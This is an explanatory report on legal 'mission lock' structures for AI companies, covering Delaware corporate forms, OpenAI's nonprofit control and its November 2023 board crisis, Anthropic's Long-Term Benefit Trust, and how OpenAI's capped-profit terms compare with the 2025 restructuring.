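# Mission-locked corporate structures as private substitutes for public control of AI

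## What a mission lock is and what public control means

A mission lock is any legal device meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated purpose. The idea took shape among investors in social enterprises, which are businesses that pursue a social aim alongside profit. During Britain's presidency of the G8 group of large economies, a taskforce on social investment looked for ways to "lock in" a company's social aim, as Alliance magazine recounts. *Balancing purpose and profit* (2014), a survey by the law firm Orrick, catalogued the legal means available in each G8 country. The chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely has a device called "Tony's Mission Lock". B Lab Europe, part of a network that certifies socially minded companies, presents it as a way to secure the company's mission irrevocably.

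Two leading AI companies have adopted mission locks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later put a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. It restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), special shares that let them elect a majority of the company's board.

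Anthropic's founders wanted a lock because they expected AI to cause great harm to people who have no dealings with the company, and the law had not caught up. Critics object that such locks amount to private trusteeship where there should be democratic accountability, because people whom the public can neither choose nor remove hold power on its behalf.

### The ordinary company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's company law is the usual starting point. Shareholders supply money in return for shares, which normally carry one vote each, and they use those votes to elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and other senior managers, who hire everyone else.

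Owning shares does not give anyone the right to run the business. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's "business and affairs" under the direction of its board, and a shareholder who dislikes a decision must usually wait and vote for different directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can, with some exceptions, remove a director at any time without giving a reason. A few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of substantially all the company's assets, generally need approval from both the board and the shareholders.

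Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which oblige them to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, and forbids them to use their position for personal gain. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both fairly leniently. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision the board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflict of interest. Normally, only gross negligence breaches the duty of care.

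Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, which creates a problem for a company with a public mission. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). An AI company's board could therefore justify delaying a dangerous product because a disaster would ruin the business. It would find it harder to defend a delay that protected the public but only lost shareholders money, although courts seldom look closely at such decisions under the business judgment rule. Lawyers disagree about how much freedom directors have. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it left that question aside and pointed to incentives: only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors,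 and companies often pay directors in shares. Outsiders therefore have little power to hold directors accountable, even when directors are legally free to protect them.

### Five legal forms

A **nonprofit corporation** has a board but no shareholders, and it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. Some nonprofits have members who vote much as shareholders do, while in others the directors choose their own successors. No shareholders can vote to abandon the mission, but often no outside body can vote to remove the directors either. Orrick found that G8 governments generally reserve tax relief for organisations that put the mission first and do not seek to return profits to anyone. A nonprofit can also own a for-profit company, and this is nonprofit control when the nonprofit's board appoints and removes the people who run the company.

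In a **charitable trust**, trustees hold property for a purpose that the law recognises as charitable, such as the relief of poverty. Most private trusts have specific beneficiaries who can take a neglectful trustee to court. A charitable trust serves the public at large, so someone else has to enforce it. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains that in England this is the attorney general's job. American states follow the same practice. A state attorney general is the state's chief law officer and supervises charitable corporations as well as charitable trusts. A public official can therefore go to court to keep the property committed to its purpose.

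A **purpose trust** likewise serves a purpose instead of particular people, but the purpose need not be charitable. English courts have traditionally refused to recognise such trusts because nobody could ask a judge to enforce them. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, solves this problem by letting the document that creates the trust name an "enforcer" and give that person the exclusive right to sue. If no enforcer is available, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, appoints one. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, someone with only "a general public interest" in the purpose cannot petition for an appointment. Under a separate section of the Delaware Code, the court can also remove a trustee or an enforcer for a breach of trust or for unfitness. It can do so on its own initiative or at the request of the trust's creator, a beneficiary or another officeholder.

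In a purpose trust, then, an enforcer usually picked by the trust's creators does the job that an attorney general does for a charity. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes purpose trusts as a way for business owners to hand on a company so that its decision-makers do not personally gain from higher profits. Anthropic's Trust is also a purpose trust, and it shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware's default rule, people would not be entitled to ask for an enforcer merely because they are part of the humanity that the trust is meant to benefit.

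A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The form changes what directors may lawfully aim at, but shareholders still elect them and the company can still pay dividends, as in an ordinary corporation.

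The balancing duty is loose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance those interests. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Leaving the form has also become easier since 2020, when Delaware dropped its requirement that a supermajority of shareholders approve entering or abandoning PBC status, as Cooley notes. The board and an ordinary majority of the votes can now turn a PBC back into a conventional company, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

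The Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026. Investors in a private PBC had agreed to a financing that would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the committee of directors that negotiated it. The court dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control. The decision confirms that a PBC's board has wide freedom. It is still unclear whether a board that neglected its public benefit would ever lose in court, since these plaintiffs complained mainly about money.

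**Special voting shares** separate control of a company from the money invested in it by giving holders more, fewer or different votes than their financial stake would suggest. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Founders use special voting shares most often. In 2025, 41 percent of American companies going public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

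The same technique can protect a mission. In the "golden share" model that Thomas (2022) examines in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, managers hold all the ordinary votes, investors hold all the rights to profit, and an independent foundation holds one share with a veto over a sale of the company or a change of its mission. Thomas points out that the veto stops investors from diverting the company from its mission but doesn't oblige managers to pursue it. Because investors can no longer vote them out, managers can have more freedom than before.

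Companies can combine these forms. Anthropic is a PBC, and a purpose trust holds the special share that elects most of its directors. The filing for its planned share sale in October 2026 adds a second special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide. That share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that neither share carries any right to profits.

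### Public control

Public control means control by bodies that answer to voters, or to the law that voters' representatives make. Legislation is the broadest form because a statute can bind every company, including those that never promised anything. Under a statute, a regulatory agency can write detailed rules, inspect, license and fine. Supervision of charities is also public control, because attorneys general act for the public and, in California and Delaware, are elected. Courts can make a company pay for harm or stop breaking the law, but only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, sues. Under public ownership, a government holds some or all of a company's shares and uses the votes that come with them.

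These forms of public control take effect at different times. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compared liability with regulation as ways of governing the release of powerful AI models for anyone to download. Liability is more flexible and usually less burdensome, but a claimant must prove what caused the harm, generally after it has happened. Regulation can require a risk assessment or a licence before release. It costs companies more to comply with, and it risks regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it.

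The border between public control and a mission lock is not sharp, because every lock depends on public law to some degree. Delaware's elected legislature wrote the PBC statute, and Delaware's judges apply it. But the statute leaves the balancing to directors whom private shareholders elect. Those directors would decide whether to release a risky model, and the company's PBC status alone would not give voters or public officials a say. Seger and colleagues similarly observe that becoming a PBC does not require a company to involve the public at all.

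They also propose a purpose trust that holds a golden share and answers to a committee of citizens, either drawn by lot or elected by the company's stakeholders. This arrangement is harder to classify because it would give members of the public real power inside the company. But if the company set up the committee voluntarily, the committee's authority would rest on private documents, and anyone able to amend those documents could abolish it. The arrangement would be much closer to public control if a statute required the committee.

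### Five questions to ask of any device

Names are a poor guide to how these arrangements work. Two companies can both have a "trust" or a "foundation" and give it very different powers. Five questions get at the substance:

1. Who holds the power?
2. Who appoints them?
3. What can they do?
4. Who can override them?
5. Who can make them act?

The last two are easy to confuse. An override is a vote by which shareholders, founders or employees can change or end a mission lock without its guardians' consent, so it measures how firmly the lock holds against people who want to remove it. Making the guardians act is a separate problem, because trustees may have every power they need and face no threat of an override, yet still do nothing when the company drifts from its mission.

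In an ordinary listed company, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, the board holds the power and delegates most of it to managers. Shareholders elect the directors, usually from candidates nominated by the existing board. The directors can do nearly anything lawful, such as setting strategy, dismissing the chief executive, and launching or withdrawing a product. If the company has a mission statement, they can drop it. Shareholders can override the directors by voting down a merger or electing a new board. They are also the people who can make directors act, by threatening to vote them out or by suing them for breach of duty. Regulators and prosecutors can force the company to obey the law but not to follow its mission.

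Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a declared social mission when it sold shares to the public in 2015, but no lock to protect it. Two years later investors complained about poor sales growth, and the board replaced the chief executive with a former executive of eBay, one of the giants Etsy had tried to set itself apart from. Thomas recounts that Etsy then disbanded the team that oversaw its mission. It also let its B Corp certification lapse, because keeping this private seal of approval for social enterprises would have meant becoming a benefit corporation. By September 2021 the share price had risen by more than 2,100 percent under the new chief executive, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen by 87 percent. Some observers felt that the old Etsy had disappeared. Employees lost enthusiasm and users complained about a flood of mass-produced goods,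 but neither group had a vote on the board.

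## Nonprofit control of OpenAI and the November 2023 board crisis

Unlike Etsy, OpenAI started without shareholders. It introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and other donors committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

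The founding documents in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general, dedicate OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after its debts were paid would go to another charity or to a government for public use. Because the attorney general supervised OpenAI, it was always under some public control.

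OpenAI published a Charter in spring 2018. Jack Clark (2018), who then worked for OpenAI, told Congress that April that the document "governs" how the organisation approached its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

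Outsiders had little means of holding OpenAI to these promises. The Charter promised to help a rival but left the terms to "case-by-case agreements". An attorney general could act if the nonprofit violated its charitable purpose, but its original certificate of incorporation defined that purpose as funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public, which was much vaguer than the Charter. OpenAI could also change its promises. The principles it issued in 2026 contain fewer commitments about its own conduct, according to index.vn.

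By 2019 OpenAI's leaders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI therefore set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in the partnership, but their returns were capped.

### The chain of control

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose one another. Under the bylaws that took effect in January 2016, they were the nonprofit's only members, so they alone could elect directors, remove them and amend the bylaws. A majority could remove a director with or without cause by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. OpenAI evidently revised these bylaws later, because they allowed at most seven directors and the board had eight by March 2019, but the basic arrangement lasted. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from November 2023, describes a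 board that could add or remove members by majority vote and was "answerable only to itself".

OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). Until the restructuring of October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, according to David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026).

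Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake, and OpenAI put this warning in large purple boxes at the front of their paperwork. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company holding stakes in OpenAI, warned that the company "may never make a profit" and could reinvest all its cash. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake at any one time, and those with one could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

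Investors could not elect or remove directors, but Microsoft could block major changes to the company. The technology news site GeekWire examined more than 200 documents, many of them from Musk's lawsuit, including an OpenAI memo from June 2019 about Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion. According to the memo, "Major Decisions", including any merger, dissolution or change of structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block them alone. This power was in tension with the Charter. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. After Microsoft invested, such a merger would have needed Microsoft's consent.

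In return, the board kept the power to end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI.

### The dismissal and its reversal

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Removing Altman required four votes, so the three independent directors needed at least one insider's vote.

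The directors also depended on insiders for information. Toner and McCauley learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. McCauley found this "extremely concerning", while Toner was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman responded that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the launch was only a "research preview" of existing technology. The nonprofit seems to have had no staff to keep the directors better informed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at trial that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, GeekWire reported.

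Sutskever supplied the fourth vote and much of the evidence. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he had written at the independent directors' request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

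On Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day and published their decision immediately. The only reason given in the announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion by then, heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

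By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and it was ready to register on Monday morning. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati had used her two days in charge to push for the return of Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire both men and their colleagues, an offer it then extended to all of OpenAI's employees, as Piedmont Exedra recounts.

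On Monday, staff said in a letter that they might accept that offer and leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. In the end, 738 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever. He later testified that he changed sides because he believed "the company would be destroyed" otherwise, CTech reports.

Employees signed partly out of loyalty to Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Employees had few other ways to turn their stakes into cash, because the Aestas agreement required the company's consent for transfers. A standard grant vested over four years, and employees who left early lost the unvested part. They also lost the vested part unless they signed a release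 of legal claims within 60 days.

These terms would normally discourage a mass resignation, but Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky because the company was prepared to make up the loss. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. It is impossible to tell how many employees would have signed the letter without that offer.

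Tuesday's talks were about who would sit on the next board. Altman, who was then neither chief executive nor a director, consulted Microsoft's executives by text message. An unredacted version of the thread, which GeekWire published during the trial, shows them discussing more than a dozen names. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

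Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, got a seat although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought he was "too risky". Even so, Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, yet it was helping to choose the people who would oversee its investment on behalf of a charity.

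That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, though not as a director. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, called the changes a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

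### What the review and the trial added

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

According to the summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had accurately described their reasons in November. They had lost trust in Altman, and concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven the decision. But they had acted in haste, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

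These findings support both sides, which makes them more credible. But the committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board that existed because Altman had returned, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. After the review, the board restored Altman's seat and added three new directors.

Many of the participants testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which the court dismissed in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*). Toner testified that no single act had led to Altman's firing and described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candour (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In recorded testimony, Murati similarly accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman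 conceded that there had been "misunderstandings" but denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The testimony makes it hard to dismiss the board's complaint as a pretext, since two senior executives had made the same complaint independently of the three outside directors. It also links candour more closely to safety, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them are poorly placed to judge whether a product is safe, even if no particular product worries them.

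But Sutskever's deposition also showed that the preparation was thin. He had believed what Murati told him and had not checked several allegations with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Why legal control was not enough

Nobody has seriously disputed that the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They could decide who held which job and what the nonprofit's companies did with their property, but they could not force employees to keep working or Microsoft to keep investing. OpenAI needed both its employees and Microsoft's investment to build advanced AI.

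Money mattered so much because it paid for computing power. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes Sutskever telling the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI's lawyers also played testimony from McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, to show that the company's leaders thought it needed huge outside investment. This need shaped OpenAI's priorities well before the crisis. Murati testified that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her that reaching it was important for keeping Microsoft's investment.

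Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI because it could not afford to build a supercomputer for each company. But in November 2023 Microsoft could have carried on without OpenAI, since it held a licence to OpenAI's technology, owned the data centres and could afford to hire the people. The board had no comparable substitute for Microsoft or for OpenAI's staff.

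This weakened the board's last resort, letting the company fall apart. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The Charter gives her some support, since it treats the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI. An ordinary board could hardly tell its shareholders this. But in practice, much of the staff would have moved to Microsoft and carried on the same work in a company with no nonprofit above it. Sutskever could imagine an extreme case in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but he did not think this was one.

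Some critics concluded that the mission lock had failed. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of the business it was supposed to run. It pointed out that the attorney general can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. The events fit this reading well. The people the board supervised forced most of its members out within five days, and the largest investor vetted candidates to replace them. But no mechanism existed for overriding the board, so the directors had to agree to leave, and their successors inherited the same legal powers.

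Others blame the directors' handling of the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city", and WilmerHale's findings and Sutskever's regrets support this criticism. A more careful board might have investigated for longer, heard Altman's side, secured a successor who would not campaign for his return, and prepared Microsoft. But each step carried a risk. Sutskever expected Altman to shut the process down if word got out, and the two had already discussed whether Toner should leave the board. Warning Microsoft would have let an investor lobby against a decision that the structure was meant to shield from investors.

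A related criticism is that the directors explained too little. Employees had only one vague sentence by which to judge the removal of a popular leader, and Nadella said he never got a specific explanation either. Fewer employees might have signed the letter if the directors had explained more, but the revolt would probably have continued. The evidence was largely secondhand, its main source was working to bring Altman back, and employees would still have been concerned about their shares.

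The board's mistakes explain why this dismissal collapsed so quickly, but its dependence on others left it almost no room for mistakes. An ordinary board that bungles the removal of a chief executive can still turn to its shareholders for support. OpenAI's board was designed to have no shareholders behind it, which was meant to protect the directors from investors but also left them without allies when the staff revolted.

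The board's other powers were not necessarily as weak as its power to dismiss the chief executive. Employees might accept a delayed product more readily than the loss of their chief executive, but nobody tested this in 2023. Investors continued to treat the nonprofit's control as real. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising estimated that removing that control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. By 2024, investors had secured a right to repayment if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years.

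## Capped profit and what replaced it

OpenAI's 2019 design capped returns to investors and staff and assigned everything above the caps to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

### How the cap worked

An investor would receive either its share of the value that the company paid out or a fixed multiple of its investment, whichever was smaller:

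payout = min(s × V, m × I)

Here V is the total value available to everyone with a financial claim on the company, s is the investor's share of it, I is the amount invested and m is the multiple. For the first investors, m was 100. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion.

Suppose this investor had a 1 percent share. If the company paid out $50 billion in total, the investor would get $500 million, just as with ordinary shares. At $100 billion the investor would get $1 billion and reach the cap. At $300 billion the investor would still get $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion that an uncapped share would have earned.

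A cap this high matters only if the company succeeds spectacularly. In 2019, TechCrunch reported worries that the new OpenAI would be no different from other AI startups. OpenAI defended the cap as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer later investors a lower cap.

### Lower multiples and rising caps

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation, but not Microsoft. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects the public evidence, Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now" by 2021, apparently meaning the multiple for new investors.

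Microsoft's later investments had lower caps relative to their size. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a dossier on Musk's lawsuit, lists a cap of $20 billion on the $1 billion that Microsoft committed in 2019, or 20 times the investment. The cap was six times the investment for both the next $2 billion, in 2021, and the $10 billion that followed in January 2023. Together, these caps allowed Microsoft up to $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion.

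The 2023 deal also let the caps grow. The Information and The Economist reported that year that the caps would rise by 20 percent annually from 2025. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged this change when the post appeared. Evidence at the 2026 trial confirmed the increase, at least for Microsoft. Musk's lawyer applied it to the whole $92 billion, which would more than double that amount in four years. The dossier applies it only to the $60 billion cap from 2023, which would bring Microsoft's total to about $156 billion after four increases.

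Letting a cap rise can be justified because a fixed sum loses value the longer an investor waits for it, which gives investors a reason to press for early profits. But a 20 percent annual increase is generous compensation for waiting. Unless OpenAI's value grew about as fast, the caps would rise toward the company's full value and leave less and less for the nonprofit.

Schizer, Musk's expert witness, calculated that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to generate $275 billion before everyone reached their caps (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit had a capped claim of $6.08 billion, 100 times the agreement's $60.8 million valuation of its intellectual property. Schizer objected that this was only about 2 percent of the total, while Microsoft's claim was 15 times larger. But his percentage covers only the first $275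 billion, and the nonprofit was also due everything beyond that. His point about the annual increases, which would come out of this remainder, was stronger.

### Ordinary shares and a warrant

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares, which put no ceiling on any owner's return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through special voting rights, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

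The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that threshold at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but does not give the number of shares or the formula. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise implies a value of at least $5 trillion, and more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

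The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million.

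Those figures describe 31 December 2025. OpenAI's value has since risen a great deal, to $1.25 trillion in November 2026 according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen, because companies usually issue new shares when they raise money. In May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, its representatives put the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion, which is closer to 23 percent than 26. At 23 percent, the stake would have been worth almost $290 billion in November.

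The Foundation cannot spend most of this directly, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out when the stake was worth $130 billion. To fund grants from it, the Foundation must sell shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

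### Which terms pay the nonprofit more

Let K be the total of all capped claims. Once everyone has reached their caps, the nonprofit receives V − K under the old terms. Under the new terms it receives 0.26V, leaving the warrant aside. The old terms pay the nonprofit more when V − K > 0.26V, that is, when V > K/0.74.

K is an assumption here. Schizer's $275 billion is the best starting point, although it includes the nonprofit's own $6 billion. It also reflects the 2023 agreement, so later investments and annual increases could have made K much larger. For example, raising another $40 billion with a sixfold cap would have added $240 billion to K. The table, in billions of dollars, shows how much the answer depends on K.

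| Assumed K | Old terms pay more once V exceeds | Nonprofit's amount if V = 500 | Nonprofit's amount if V = 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 270 | 300 | 1,050 |
| 275 | 372 | 225 | 975 |
| 400 | 541 | 100 | 850 |
| 600 | 811 | 0 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 1,351 | 0 | 250 |
| New terms (26 percent) | n/a | 130 | 325 |

At the restructuring, when V was about $500 billion, the old terms were better for the nonprofit if K was below $370 billion. Schizer's figure for K is below that, and one increase of 20 percent would still leave it below, at $330 billion. A second increase would bring K to $396 billion and make the new terms better. At the valuation of November 2026, the old terms would be better unless K exceeded $925 billion.

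Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI is worth more than its original $92 billion cap whenever OpenAI is worth more than about $341 billion. Fortune put the stake at around $135 billion in October 2025.

This arithmetic treats a market valuation as money already paid out. A valuation is an average over many possible futures, and the cap gave the nonprofit most of the value in the best ones. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, and so was worth $500 billion. With K at $275 billion, the nonprofit would get $725 billion half the time, or $362.5 billion on average. Its 26 percent stake would be worth $130 billion. The more uncertain OpenAI's future was, the more the nonprofit gave up by exchanging its claim for ordinary shares.

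The longer OpenAI takes to succeed, the less the old terms favor the nonprofit. If the whole $275 billion grew by 20 percent a year and OpenAI paid investors nothing in the meantime, K would reach about $4.2 trillion after 15 increases. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion in 2040, the nonprofit would then get less than $800 billion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion under the new ones. But if only Microsoft's $60 billion cap grew, K would be about $1.1 trillion and the nonprofit would get $3.9 trillion under the old terms. The warrant would have to give the nonprofit about half the company to make up that difference. So the old terms were much better for the nonprofit if OpenAI became enormously valuable quickly, but if success came slowly, the result would depend on details of the caps that OpenAI never published.

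### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI said in May 2025 that its capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". It wanted a "normal capital structure" in which everyone held stock. Competition makes gigantic profits less likely for any single company, which reduces the value of the nonprofit's claim on them. But it also makes the cap less of a burden on investors, because they lose nothing if their returns stay below it. If investors insisted on removing the cap, they presumably thought OpenAI had a real chance of exceeding it, or they disliked the complexity.

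*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting its profit cap. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that demand for AI was far greater than expected, and that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies and do "other normal things".

This is the company's best argument, because the comparison above assumes that OpenAI would be worth the same under either set of terms. A nonprofit that owns 26 percent of a well-funded company may end up richer than one entitled to everything above the cap at an underfunded company. At $1.25 trillion, 26 percent is $325 billion. With K at $275 billion, the nonprofit would have done better under the cap only if a capped OpenAI had been worth more than $600 billion. Nobody can know whether it would have been. OpenAI was already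 worth about $500 billion when the new terms took effect, but by then investors expected the cap to be removed.

OpenAI also argued that the Foundation would get money sooner. Under the cap, it would have had to wait for investors to collect hundreds of billions of dollars before it received anything beyond its small capped claim. Bret Taylor, the chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI similarly said that "great things can start happening much sooner", according to the *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*. Early money could matter a great deal if the Foundation spends it on preparing for advanced AI.

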